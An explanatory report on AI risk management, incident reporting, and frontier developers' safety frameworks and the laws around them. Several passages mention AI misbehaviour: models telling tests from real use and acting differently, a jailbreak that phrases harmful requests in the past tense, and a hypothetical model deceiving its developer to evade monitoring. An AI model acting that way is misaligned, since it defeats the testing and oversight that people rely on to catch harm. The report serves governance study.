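# Risk management and incident reporting in AI governance

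## What are AI risk management and incident reporting for?

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could do harm, judging how likely and how bad that harm would be, and reducing the risk to a level that someone is prepared to accept. AI incident reporting means recording cases in which a system did harm, or nearly did, and passing the records to someone who can act on them. Older safety-critical industries have long had such reporting systems, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine of them for lessons that the United States could apply to AI.

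Model evaluation and adaptive regulation complement risk management and incident reporting. Model evaluation means structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Adaptive regulation means writing rules with a plan to revise them as evidence arrives. Governments and companies need all four tools because each has limits. For example, tests before release cannot cover everything users will later try, and an incident report comes too late to prevent the harm it describes.

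### The basic terms

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain buys software that reads doctors' prescriptions and prints the dose on the label. The software occasionally misses a decimal point, so 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. That flaw is a *hazard*, a condition or event that could lead to harm. The *harm* would be a patient falling ill from taking ten times the right dose, and the *risk* is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. The chain therefore has a pharmacist check every label, which removes most of the risk. The risk that remains is the *residual risk*. One morning a pharmacist corrects a wrong label before the customer arrives. This is a *near miss*, an event that caused no harm but could readily have done so. On another day nobody notices the error and the patient ends up in hospital, which is an *AI incident*.

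A hypothetical example shows why safety managers care about near misses. Suppose the software misreads one prescription in 2,000, the chain fills 400,000 a year, and the pharmacists catch nineteen errors out of twenty. The software then makes 200 errors a year, and the pharmacists catch 190 and miss ten. For every wrong label that reaches a patient, there are nineteen near misses with the same cause, and a chain that records them can find the flaw without waiting for injuries.

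How much risk a hazard poses depends on its setting. *Name it to tame it*, a page from the OECD, the intergovernmental body that drafted widely used definitions in this field, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the danger of an explosion is a larger risk if many people live nearby. The flaw in the pharmacy software would likewise be a smaller risk in a shop that sells only vitamins.

The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), but it does not require multiplying the two. Multiplication would treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of ten injuries as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 injuries, since both average a tenth of an injury. A regulator could reasonably worry more about the second, because hospitals can treat ten people at once but not 100,000. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*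 (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses the word "disaster" only for an incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

Definitions of "incident" differ. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards rather than incidents, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, also includes events that nearly caused harm.

### The governance cycle

The tools form a loop. A company assesses the risk, tests the system, releases it, monitors it in use and reports failures. The company then revises its safeguards, lawmakers revise the rules, and the assessment starts again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, also describes risk management as iterative and cyclical. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires providers of high-risk systems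 to manage risk through "a continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life, and to feed data from actual use back into that process.

Assessment is the only step that can address harms nobody has seen yet. Before the pharmacy software is built, assessors can ask what would happen if a tired pharmacist started to trust the labels, or if a customer uploaded a forged prescription. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including risks from foreseeable misuse. But assessors can list only the risks they think of.

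Testing replaces some of that guesswork with measurement, in a setting where errors hurt no one. Testers choose the inputs, so they can run two versions of the software on identical prescriptions and attribute any difference in the results to the software. Ordinary use doesn't allow this comparison, because the customers and prescriptions change along with the version. Testers can also look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at helping with a cyberattack, before they appear in ordinary use.

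Before an AI system is released, somebody has to decide that the residual risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking that judgement when an AI developer makes it. The developer can also release the system in stages, first to a small group of users or through an online service that it can restrict. This gives a first look at how real people use the system while few of them are exposed to it.

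Monitoring shows how often things go wrong in real use and whether the rate is changing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the state of this practice, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It was written by staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI testing and standards. The paper gives three reasons to monitor: to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs and gradual drift, and to notice what happens when an organisation puts the system into a new setting. It also reports that validated methods barely exist yet and that practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for guidance.

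Companies' own monitoring needs to be supplemented by incident reporting, partly because their instruments miss a lot. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Reporting also brings together evidence that is scattered across organisations. A pharmacy that mislabels one bottle may treat it as an isolated mistake, but an authority that receives the same account from eleven pharmacies can see a defect in the product. Sidhu and colleagues stress that someone has to analyse the causes of reported incidents before the risk goes down.

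Revision happens at two levels. The provider fixes the software, and the testers add the missed decimal point to their next round of tests. Lawmakers can find out whether they aimed the rules at the right thing, which they cannot learn from any single company's monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, starts from the premise that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. Reports of what went wrong can then show whether any existing agency has the power to deal with a problem. The report also calls for lawmakers to be able to replace a legal threshold altogether when the quantity it measures stops tracking what matters. This matters because several rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training computation, and developers can now improve a model by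 letting it compute for longer when it answers, which such a threshold does not count.

### Why testing before release misses some failures

Tests miss some failures because they are rare. If the pharmacy software makes an error once in 2,000 prescriptions, a test on 1,000 of them has about a 61% chance of finding no errors (0.9995 to the power of 1,000). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the testers would need about 6,000 prescriptions, which the chain in the example fills in under a week.

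A bigger test would solve this if the test prescriptions resembled the real ones. Often they do not, and people use general-purpose models for almost anything, so nobody can list all the real uses a test should resemble. Bengio and colleagues call the result an evaluation gap. In one study they describe, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), so a buyer who compared only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

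Hostile or inventive users add to the difficulty. Researchers got past the safety training of some models by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which is easy once someone has thought of it. Rao and colleagues point to a more basic problem, that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two, so test results may not show how they will behave later.

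Testing is still necessary. A pharmacy chain can learn from its ten mislabelled bottles a year, though ten patients are harmed. But waiting for the first report would be a terrible way to learn about a model that helped somebody release a pathogen. For failures like that, risk management would have to rely mostly on assessment and testing, despite their gaps.

### The parties

The company that sells the pharmacy software is the *provider*, the EU's term for whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. The pharmacy chain, which uses the system in its work, is the *deployer*. A hospital that writes and runs its own software would be both. The provider may well have built its product on another company's general-purpose model. If that model is among the most capable, the company that trained it is a *frontier developer*. US state laws set the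 threshold at more than 10^26 operations of training computation.

The frontier developer knows what data went into the model and what problems its own tests found, and keeps much of that to itself. The deployer sees the customers but usually cannot look inside the product. *Outside evaluators*, such as independent testers and auditors, can find problems that a company's own staff miss, though companies often give them limited access. Bommasani and colleagues propose protecting these evaluators with a safe harbour, a legal promise that certain conduct, here good-faith testing, will not bring penalties.

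*Regulators* write, supervise or enforce the rules. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities check products, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a supervisory role that includes general-purpose models. In California, frontier developers report certain events to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The *affected person* is a patient in the example, but elsewhere might be a job applicant or a pedestrian. This person often had no say in the choice of the system. Providers and deployers may be unable to detect a harm that is spread thinly over many people, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that its discovery then depends on those people speaking up.

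### Two legal tracks

Some AI laws regulate systems by their use, including what they decide and about whom, while others regulate models by their capabilities, whatever the use. The EU's AI Act combines the two, regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025).

The first track covers high-stakes uses such as hiring, medicine and driving. Even a fairly simple program that screens job applicants can qualify. Article 9 of the AI Act belongs to this track, although its duties had not yet begun to apply in December 2026. American states have their own versions, which can change quickly. In May 2026 Colorado repealed its law on "high-risk" AI and replaced it with a narrower one on automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. According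 to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The second track covers frontier models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the full roll-out of the Act is due in August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The main state laws on frontier models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concentrate on catastrophic risk.

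An event can count as an incident on one track but not on the other. If the pharmacy software causes a patient's death, that meets the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", but not the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. If a frontier model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, that is a critical safety incident under SB 53 even if nobody has been harmed. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no separate category for such deception, so the event would qualify only if it led to one of the harms the definition lists.

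### What "near-term" governance means

People who work on AI policy often call all this *near-term* governance because it deals with today's systems through existing regulators, courts, standards bodies and company safety teams, or through institutions that a legislature can set up within a few years. Part of the case for it is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may be harmed in the meantime. The cycle of assessment, reporting and revision is meant to let policymakers act early and still correct their mistakes.

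"Near-term" therefore describes when the action happens, whether the harm is present or distant. Much of this work concerns present harms such as discrimination, fraud and injury, and critics disagree about whether it draws effort away from long-run risk. But a developer that reports a deceptive model to California's Office of Emergency Services is also doing near-term governance, even though the catastrophe legislators had in mind may be years away or never happen.

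## How does an AI risk management framework work, step by step?

A risk management framework is a published procedure for managing the risks of an AI system. The main general ones are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, and Articles 9 and 72 of the EU's AI Act. They involve much the same work but differ in legal force.

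| Framework | Who must follow it | Certificate | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody (voluntary) | No | Version 1.0 from 2023, under revision |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nobody (guidance) | No | 2023 edition |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a customer insists | Yes, from an outside auditor | 2023 text, adopted as a European standard in March 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None for risk management alone | Article 72 amended in 2026; duties not yet applicable |

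In a hypothetical example, an emergency department buys a triage tool, software that reads a new patient's symptoms and vital signs and rates how soon a doctor should see them. The department uses it 50,000 times a year, and it under-rates urgency in 0.2% of cases, or 100 a year. A tenth of those errors, or ten a year, would cause serious harm if nobody stepped in, for instance by leaving someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. A nurse reviews every rating and catches 80% of the errors, which leaves a residual risk of two patients seriously harmed each year.

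### Versions and names in 2026

NIST released its framework in January 2023, added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, and proposed another for operators of critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. It is now revising the core document. According to a notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), one reason is that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

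On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", although legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, 2026). NIST renamed its 2017 topic page on AI *Super intelligence*, but still listed the framework there under its old name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some other agencies still use "AI". Anyone looking for US guidance may now have to search for both terms. For example, the bank regulator OCC (2026) wrote a framework for its examiners that covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence", with risk tiers and human-review controls much like those for any other AI.

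The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. It gives advice rather than requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, and *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes it as the first management system standard for AI. A management system is the set of policies, assigned duties, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence rules for the auditors (BSI, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, 2025). Accreditation bodies check the certification companies, and an American one approved DQS in February (DQS, 2026).

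Europe adopted the standard in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The catalogue entry for the Dutch edition, Netherlands Standards' *NEN-EN-ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), lists the text as identical to that of 2023. The EU must also cite a European standard in its Official Journal before the standard creates a legal presumption that a product conforms to the AI Act, as a retailer's note on the Irish edition, I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, points out.

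### The steps, applied to the triage tool

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says they are not a checklist and that an organisation can perform them in almost any order, though it expects most to start with govern and then map.

*Govern* means settling who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The hospital's executives, rather than its IT department, take responsibility for the decision to use the tool. The hospital also keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains the staff, and writes a plan for when the tool fails or is retired. Because the hospital bought the tool, it also has to agree with the seller on who does what. A NIST document maps this task to the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities, so a hospital that has done the work for either the framework or the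 standard has done part of it for the other.

*Map* means describing the setting, including who uses the tool, on which patients, and what staff can do when they disagree with it. The team might discover that the provider trained the tool on adults, while the department also treats children. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires the provider to give special consideration to people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. Mapping supplies the first number in the example, the 50,000 from the department's attendance records. At the end of this step, before paying for any tests, the hospital decides whether it needs the tool at all.

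The 0.2% comes from *Measure*. NIST wants the organisation to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to real use. The hospital could run the tool on the records of 5,000 past patients and have senior doctors rate the same patients without seeing the tool's answers. If the doctors find ten under-rated patients, the estimate is 0.2%. Because ten is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.37% (a 95% confidence interval), so the tool could make between 48 and 184 errors a year rather than 100.

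The share of errors that would cause serious harm, assumed here to be one in ten, is harder to estimate. If one of the ten errors in the sample was dangerous, the true share could be under 1% or as high as 45%. No single hospital can estimate this share precisely from its own tests. NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. The provider can also pool results from all its customers.

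For the 80% figure, the hospital has to test its nurses as well as the software. It could slip ratings it knows are wrong into the nurses' ordinary queue and count how many they correct, with a safeguard so that no patient waits because of the test. A classroom exercise would probably give too high a figure, since people look harder when they know they are looking for errors.

Multiplying the numbers gives 50,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, where 0.2 is the share of errors that the nurses miss. Mistakes in the inputs also multiply. If the error rate, the share of errors that are dangerous and the share missed are each twice as high as the hospital thinks, the result is 16.

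Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. If the provider had committed to showing, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.25%, ten errors in 5,000 cases would fail the test. The estimated rate would be 0.2%, but the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 0.34%. The provider would then have to test the tool on more patients or improve it. Without a threshold set in advance, it could have advertised the 0.2% rate without doing either.

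*Manage* means acting on the results. NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, describes it as standard practice to formally weigh a system's risks against its benefits, and notes that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. If the hospital goes ahead, it can ask for the tool to be recalibrated, add safeguards, or limit which patients it uses the tool for.

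The AI Act requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and then supply information and, where appropriate, training. The nurse's review is a control, so the provider should first ask whether the tool itself could be more cautious, for instance by rating doubtful cases as urgent. If that halved the under-ratings, serious harms would fall from two to one. More cautious ratings would also move some healthier patients to the front of the queue and make everyone else wait longer, and the provider would have to assess that risk too.

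### Who decides whether two is acceptable?

Under NIST's framework, the hospital decides how much risk is acceptable. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) prescribes no risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its goals. It directs organisations to follow existing laws and professional rules, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. The natural time to do this is before the test results arrive, because a board that already knows the results will probably choose a limit that allows them.

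Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgement. The provider runs the process, so it makes the first judgement, and a regulator might later disagree. The provider also sees a higher total of harms than any one hospital does. If it sells the tool to 200 similar hospitals and each has two serious harms a year, the total is 400 a year.

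Lawyers have argued about this test since the Act was a draft. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original version unworkable and favoured amendments that would add reasonableness, costs and benefits, more stakeholder involvement, and guidance from regulators. The enacted article moved some way in this direction by covering only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But it does not explicitly weigh costs against benefits, and a later article, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, argued that further guidance was still needed.

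The disagreement matters because the figure of two patients seriously harmed a year means little without a comparison. NIST similarly says that a system meant to assist or replace people needs a human baseline. If five patients a year would come to serious harm with nurses working without the tool, the tool prevents three cases. If only one would, the tool adds a case. A rule based only on residual risk would treat both situations alike.

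Comparing totals doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. The three patients spared and the two harmed could come from different groups, and nobody consulted either group. NIST's framework provides for consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation that creates the risk also decides how much to consult them.

### What happens if the nurses defer to the tool?

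The calculation assumes that nurses catch four out of five errors. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and that they often see them as more objective than humans. The triage tool would encourage this attitude because it is usually right. It makes one error in 500 ratings, so a nurse who reviews 50 ratings a shift would see an error about once every ten shifts, and the nurse's attention would very likely slip.

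| Share of errors nurses catch | Corrections recorded per year | Errors missed | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 8 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The second column can mislead anyone monitoring the tool, because nurses record fewer corrections as they become less attentive, and on a dashboard this looks as if the software is improving. Serious harms rise at the same time, but the numbers are so small that the hospital could easily attribute the increase to chance. Even if the true average stayed at two a year, there would be four or more serious harms in about one year in seven.

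So the hospital needs a measure that does not depend on the nurses' corrections. It could have senior doctors re-rate a random sample of the cases in which nurse and tool agreed, or keep inserting ratings it knows are wrong. More directly, nurses could enter their own rating before seeing the tool's. That should reduce deference to the tool, though it uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

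At this stage, Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The data may come from deployers, such as the hospital, or from other sources. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this monitoring also matters for systems that continue to learn after release. A provider that collected only the nurses' corrections might formally comply and still miss the problem in the table. Guidance could help, but the 2026 amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish it, together with a template for the plan, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*.

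If a patient is seriously harmed and the provider has to report it, risk management starts again. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could interfere with finding the cause.

### Known weaknesses, and replies to them

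Many organisations use a *risk matrix* instead of a calculation like the one above. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and organisations deal first with the risks that rank highest on both. This can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the hospital gives likelihood a score of 1 for fewer than ten events a year, 2 for 10 to 99, and 3 for 100 or more. It gives severity a score of 1 for a delay, 2 for a longer hospital stay, and 3 for permanent injury or death. Then it multiplies the two scores. Nine permanent injuries a year score 3, while ten longer stays score 4, so the hospital would deal with the longer stays first. The matrix can also miss large changes within a category. If the nurses' catch rate fell from 80% to 20%, serious harms would rise from two a year to eight, but the score would stay at 3.

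The matrix can help to sort a long list quickly, since a hospital with 60 AI systems cannot run a 5,000-patient study on each. Finer bands would reduce the errors but not eliminate them, because the matrix could still put two risks on either side of an edge in the wrong order. A hospital that already has the estimates "two" and "eight" gains nothing by converting both into a 3. Neither NIST's core document nor Article 9 requires a matrix, so an organisation can drop it wherever it has better information.

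Violations of rights can't be scored this way. If 5,000 of the 50,000 patients speak through an interpreter and 40 of the 100 errors affect them, their error rate is 0.8%, six times that of everyone else. Yet the total is still 100, and the residual risk may still be two. The provider cannot ignore this disparity, because Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. But it has no clear way to choose a severity score for discrimination, or to decide how many minutes of shorter waiting would make up for it. Agarwal and Nene observe that a law may require a fairness assessment without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools for doing one.

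The hospital could treat rights as limits rather than quantities to trade, by setting a maximum gap between groups and rejecting any tool that exceeds it, however good the average. NIST's framework allows this because it lists fairness as a separate thing to evaluate. Someone still has to choose the limit and the groups, and small groups again mean small samples. A test that finds only ten errors could easily miss a sixfold gap.

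Uncertain probabilities are a more general problem. NIST acknowledges that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily high or low, and in its playbook it tells organisations to record which risks they will not measure and explain why. For the triage tool, the hospital can handle the uncertainty reasonably well by reporting ranges and collecting more data. It could have nurses rate every patient independently for the first three months, which would yield about 12,500 comparisons before anyone relied on the tool. This works because under-rated patients are common enough to count. Catastrophes that have not happened provide no such data, which is one reason frontier developers rely on tests of what a model can do in their safety frameworks.

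Organisations may also complete the paperwork without making their AI safer. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, so two certified hospitals could have very different rates of serious harm. NIST admits that organisations can oversimplify or game their measurements, and that using its framework will not by itself create accountability or the right incentives. Agarwal and Nene add that neither the NIST framework nor the AI Act contains the detailed procedures needed for consistent practice. An organisation could therefore produce well-written documentation for a badly tested tool.

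The best defence of keeping records is that they can be useful later, if someone reads them, even when they don't make anyone safer at the time. If a patient dies, the file shows who accepted the risk, on what evidence, and whether the nurses' catch rate was measured or guessed. An investigator can then find the faulty assumption, and other hospitals can check whether they made it too.

### Is there evidence that frameworks reduce harm?

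NIST published its framework without such evidence. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left evaluation to future work and encouraged organisations to check periodically whether the framework had improved their own risk management. It mostly expected better processes, documentation, awareness and culture. These improvements might well lead to fewer injured patients, but achieving them does not show that fewer patients were injured.

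Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026), a blog post from a compliance vendor, lists AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI, Snowflake, Salesforce and ServiceNow as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and says that corporate customers increasingly want to see one. This is some evidence of demand, though the vendor has an interest in that demand. It does not show that certified companies cause less harm than others, or that a framework has reduced harm.

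Researchers could test whether a framework reduces harm by having some hospitals adopt it a year before others and comparing the results. If adoption cut serious harms from two a year to one at each hospital, the study would need roughly 24 hospitals in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the hospitals differed much to begin with. Counting missed errors through blind re-rating would require fewer hospitals, because missed errors are ten times as common as serious harms.

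## How do frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and do they keep to their own rules?

Frontier developers have no past catastrophes from which to estimate risk, so they look for model abilities that would make one feasible. Their safety frameworks, the published accounts of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, mostly follow the same pattern. The developer names a severe outcome, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It then describes a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a model would make that outcome feasible. It tests its models against the threshold and sets out stronger safeguards for those that cross it.

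The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the risk framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One of its thresholds is an AI system that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards for this threshold include filters that block dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

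Unlike the hospital's calculation, a threshold indicates whether a model could help with an attack, not how many people would try one or how many would succeed. The developer avoids guessing at those numbers, but as a result never calculates a residual risk that could be compared with a limit.

### A worked example: AI that does AI research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automated research. The fear is that AI could speed up AI development so much that all the other threats arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed in either of two cases.

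One criterion is that the developer's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for up to five times what they cost. If those people cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, AI that did all their work for $5 billion a year would meet the criterion.

The other is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. The new rate has to be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. In Anthropic's illustration, developers use three times as much computation each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" computation grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Growth of 40-fold in a year would fall short, because it is only about 1.7 times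 the old rate (log 40 ÷ log 9).

Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 to address cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have cut growth from ninefold a year to threefold, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold, AI has doubled the rate of progress. The threshold is still not crossed, because progress is no faster than before, and Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That is a fair reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway growth. But if the shortage ended and the tools still doubled the rate, growth would jump to 81-fold a year, and Anthropic would cross the threshold even though its models were no more capable. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

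After a model crosses a risk threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for trouble, fund ambitious security research, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results with an outside review. It separately lists what the whole industry should do. Under that list, a developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

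Anthropic used to make stronger commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's scaling policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if every relevant competitor can already make a strong safety case and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

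### What the law requires

Company frameworks came before the laws, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such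 as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But it sets no capability threshold, requires no particular safeguard and sets no limit on the risk. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, now follows SB 53 closely. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature removed that ban in later amendments.

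The EU's rules are more detailed. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs up first identifies the risks, which always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company works out scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with acceptance criteria it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess it again, or hold the model back. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model.

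| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding |
| Who sets the thresholds? | The company | The company | The company, in advance and in measurable terms |
| Who decides that a risk is acceptable? | The company | The company | The company, using its own criteria |
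| Must it hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable? | Only if its framework commits it to | Only if its framework commits it to | Yes |
| Outside testing | The company describes its approach | The company describes its approach | Expected, with exceptions |

The Code therefore requires a procedure, whereas the state laws mostly require a document. Even under the Code, a company with lax acceptance criteria could follow every step and release a dangerous model. The AI Office can challenge the criteria, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic that mentions computing deals worth $500 billion, half a million times that maximum penalty.

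All these laws also require developers to report certain incidents. That duty does not depend on how strict the company's own thresholds are.

### How good are the frameworks?

Independent graders have given developers' safety frameworks low marks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so almost half the available marks were for things that no company had adequately described. Hardly any framework gave a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate.

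The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Eight experts marked eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent the worst outcomes from far more capable AI.

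Both sets of grades depend on what the graders think a good framework looks like. A company could reasonably reply that a numerical risk tolerance is of little use when nobody can measure the risk, which is roughly why Anthropic now asks for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of controls. The framework study also graded documents, and a company can ignore a good document or describe a careful operation badly. Both gradings predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so they are weaker evidence about the frameworks in force at the end of 2026 than about those the new laws inherited.

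### Do companies follow them?

A developer can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Anthropic's changelog lists five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who oversee its public mission, the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. Other changes loosened the policy. Also in July, Anthropic replaced a rule that all staff with regular clearance should see the unredacted report with a rule that at least 200 employees should see it.

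On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing a model, from the threats that its "ASL-3" level of security has to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. The company argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards. The argument may be right, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether Anthropic was correcting its standard or weakening it just before having to meet it.

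In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and The Midas Project said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own rules is usually also the first to interpret them, so vague wording benefits the company.

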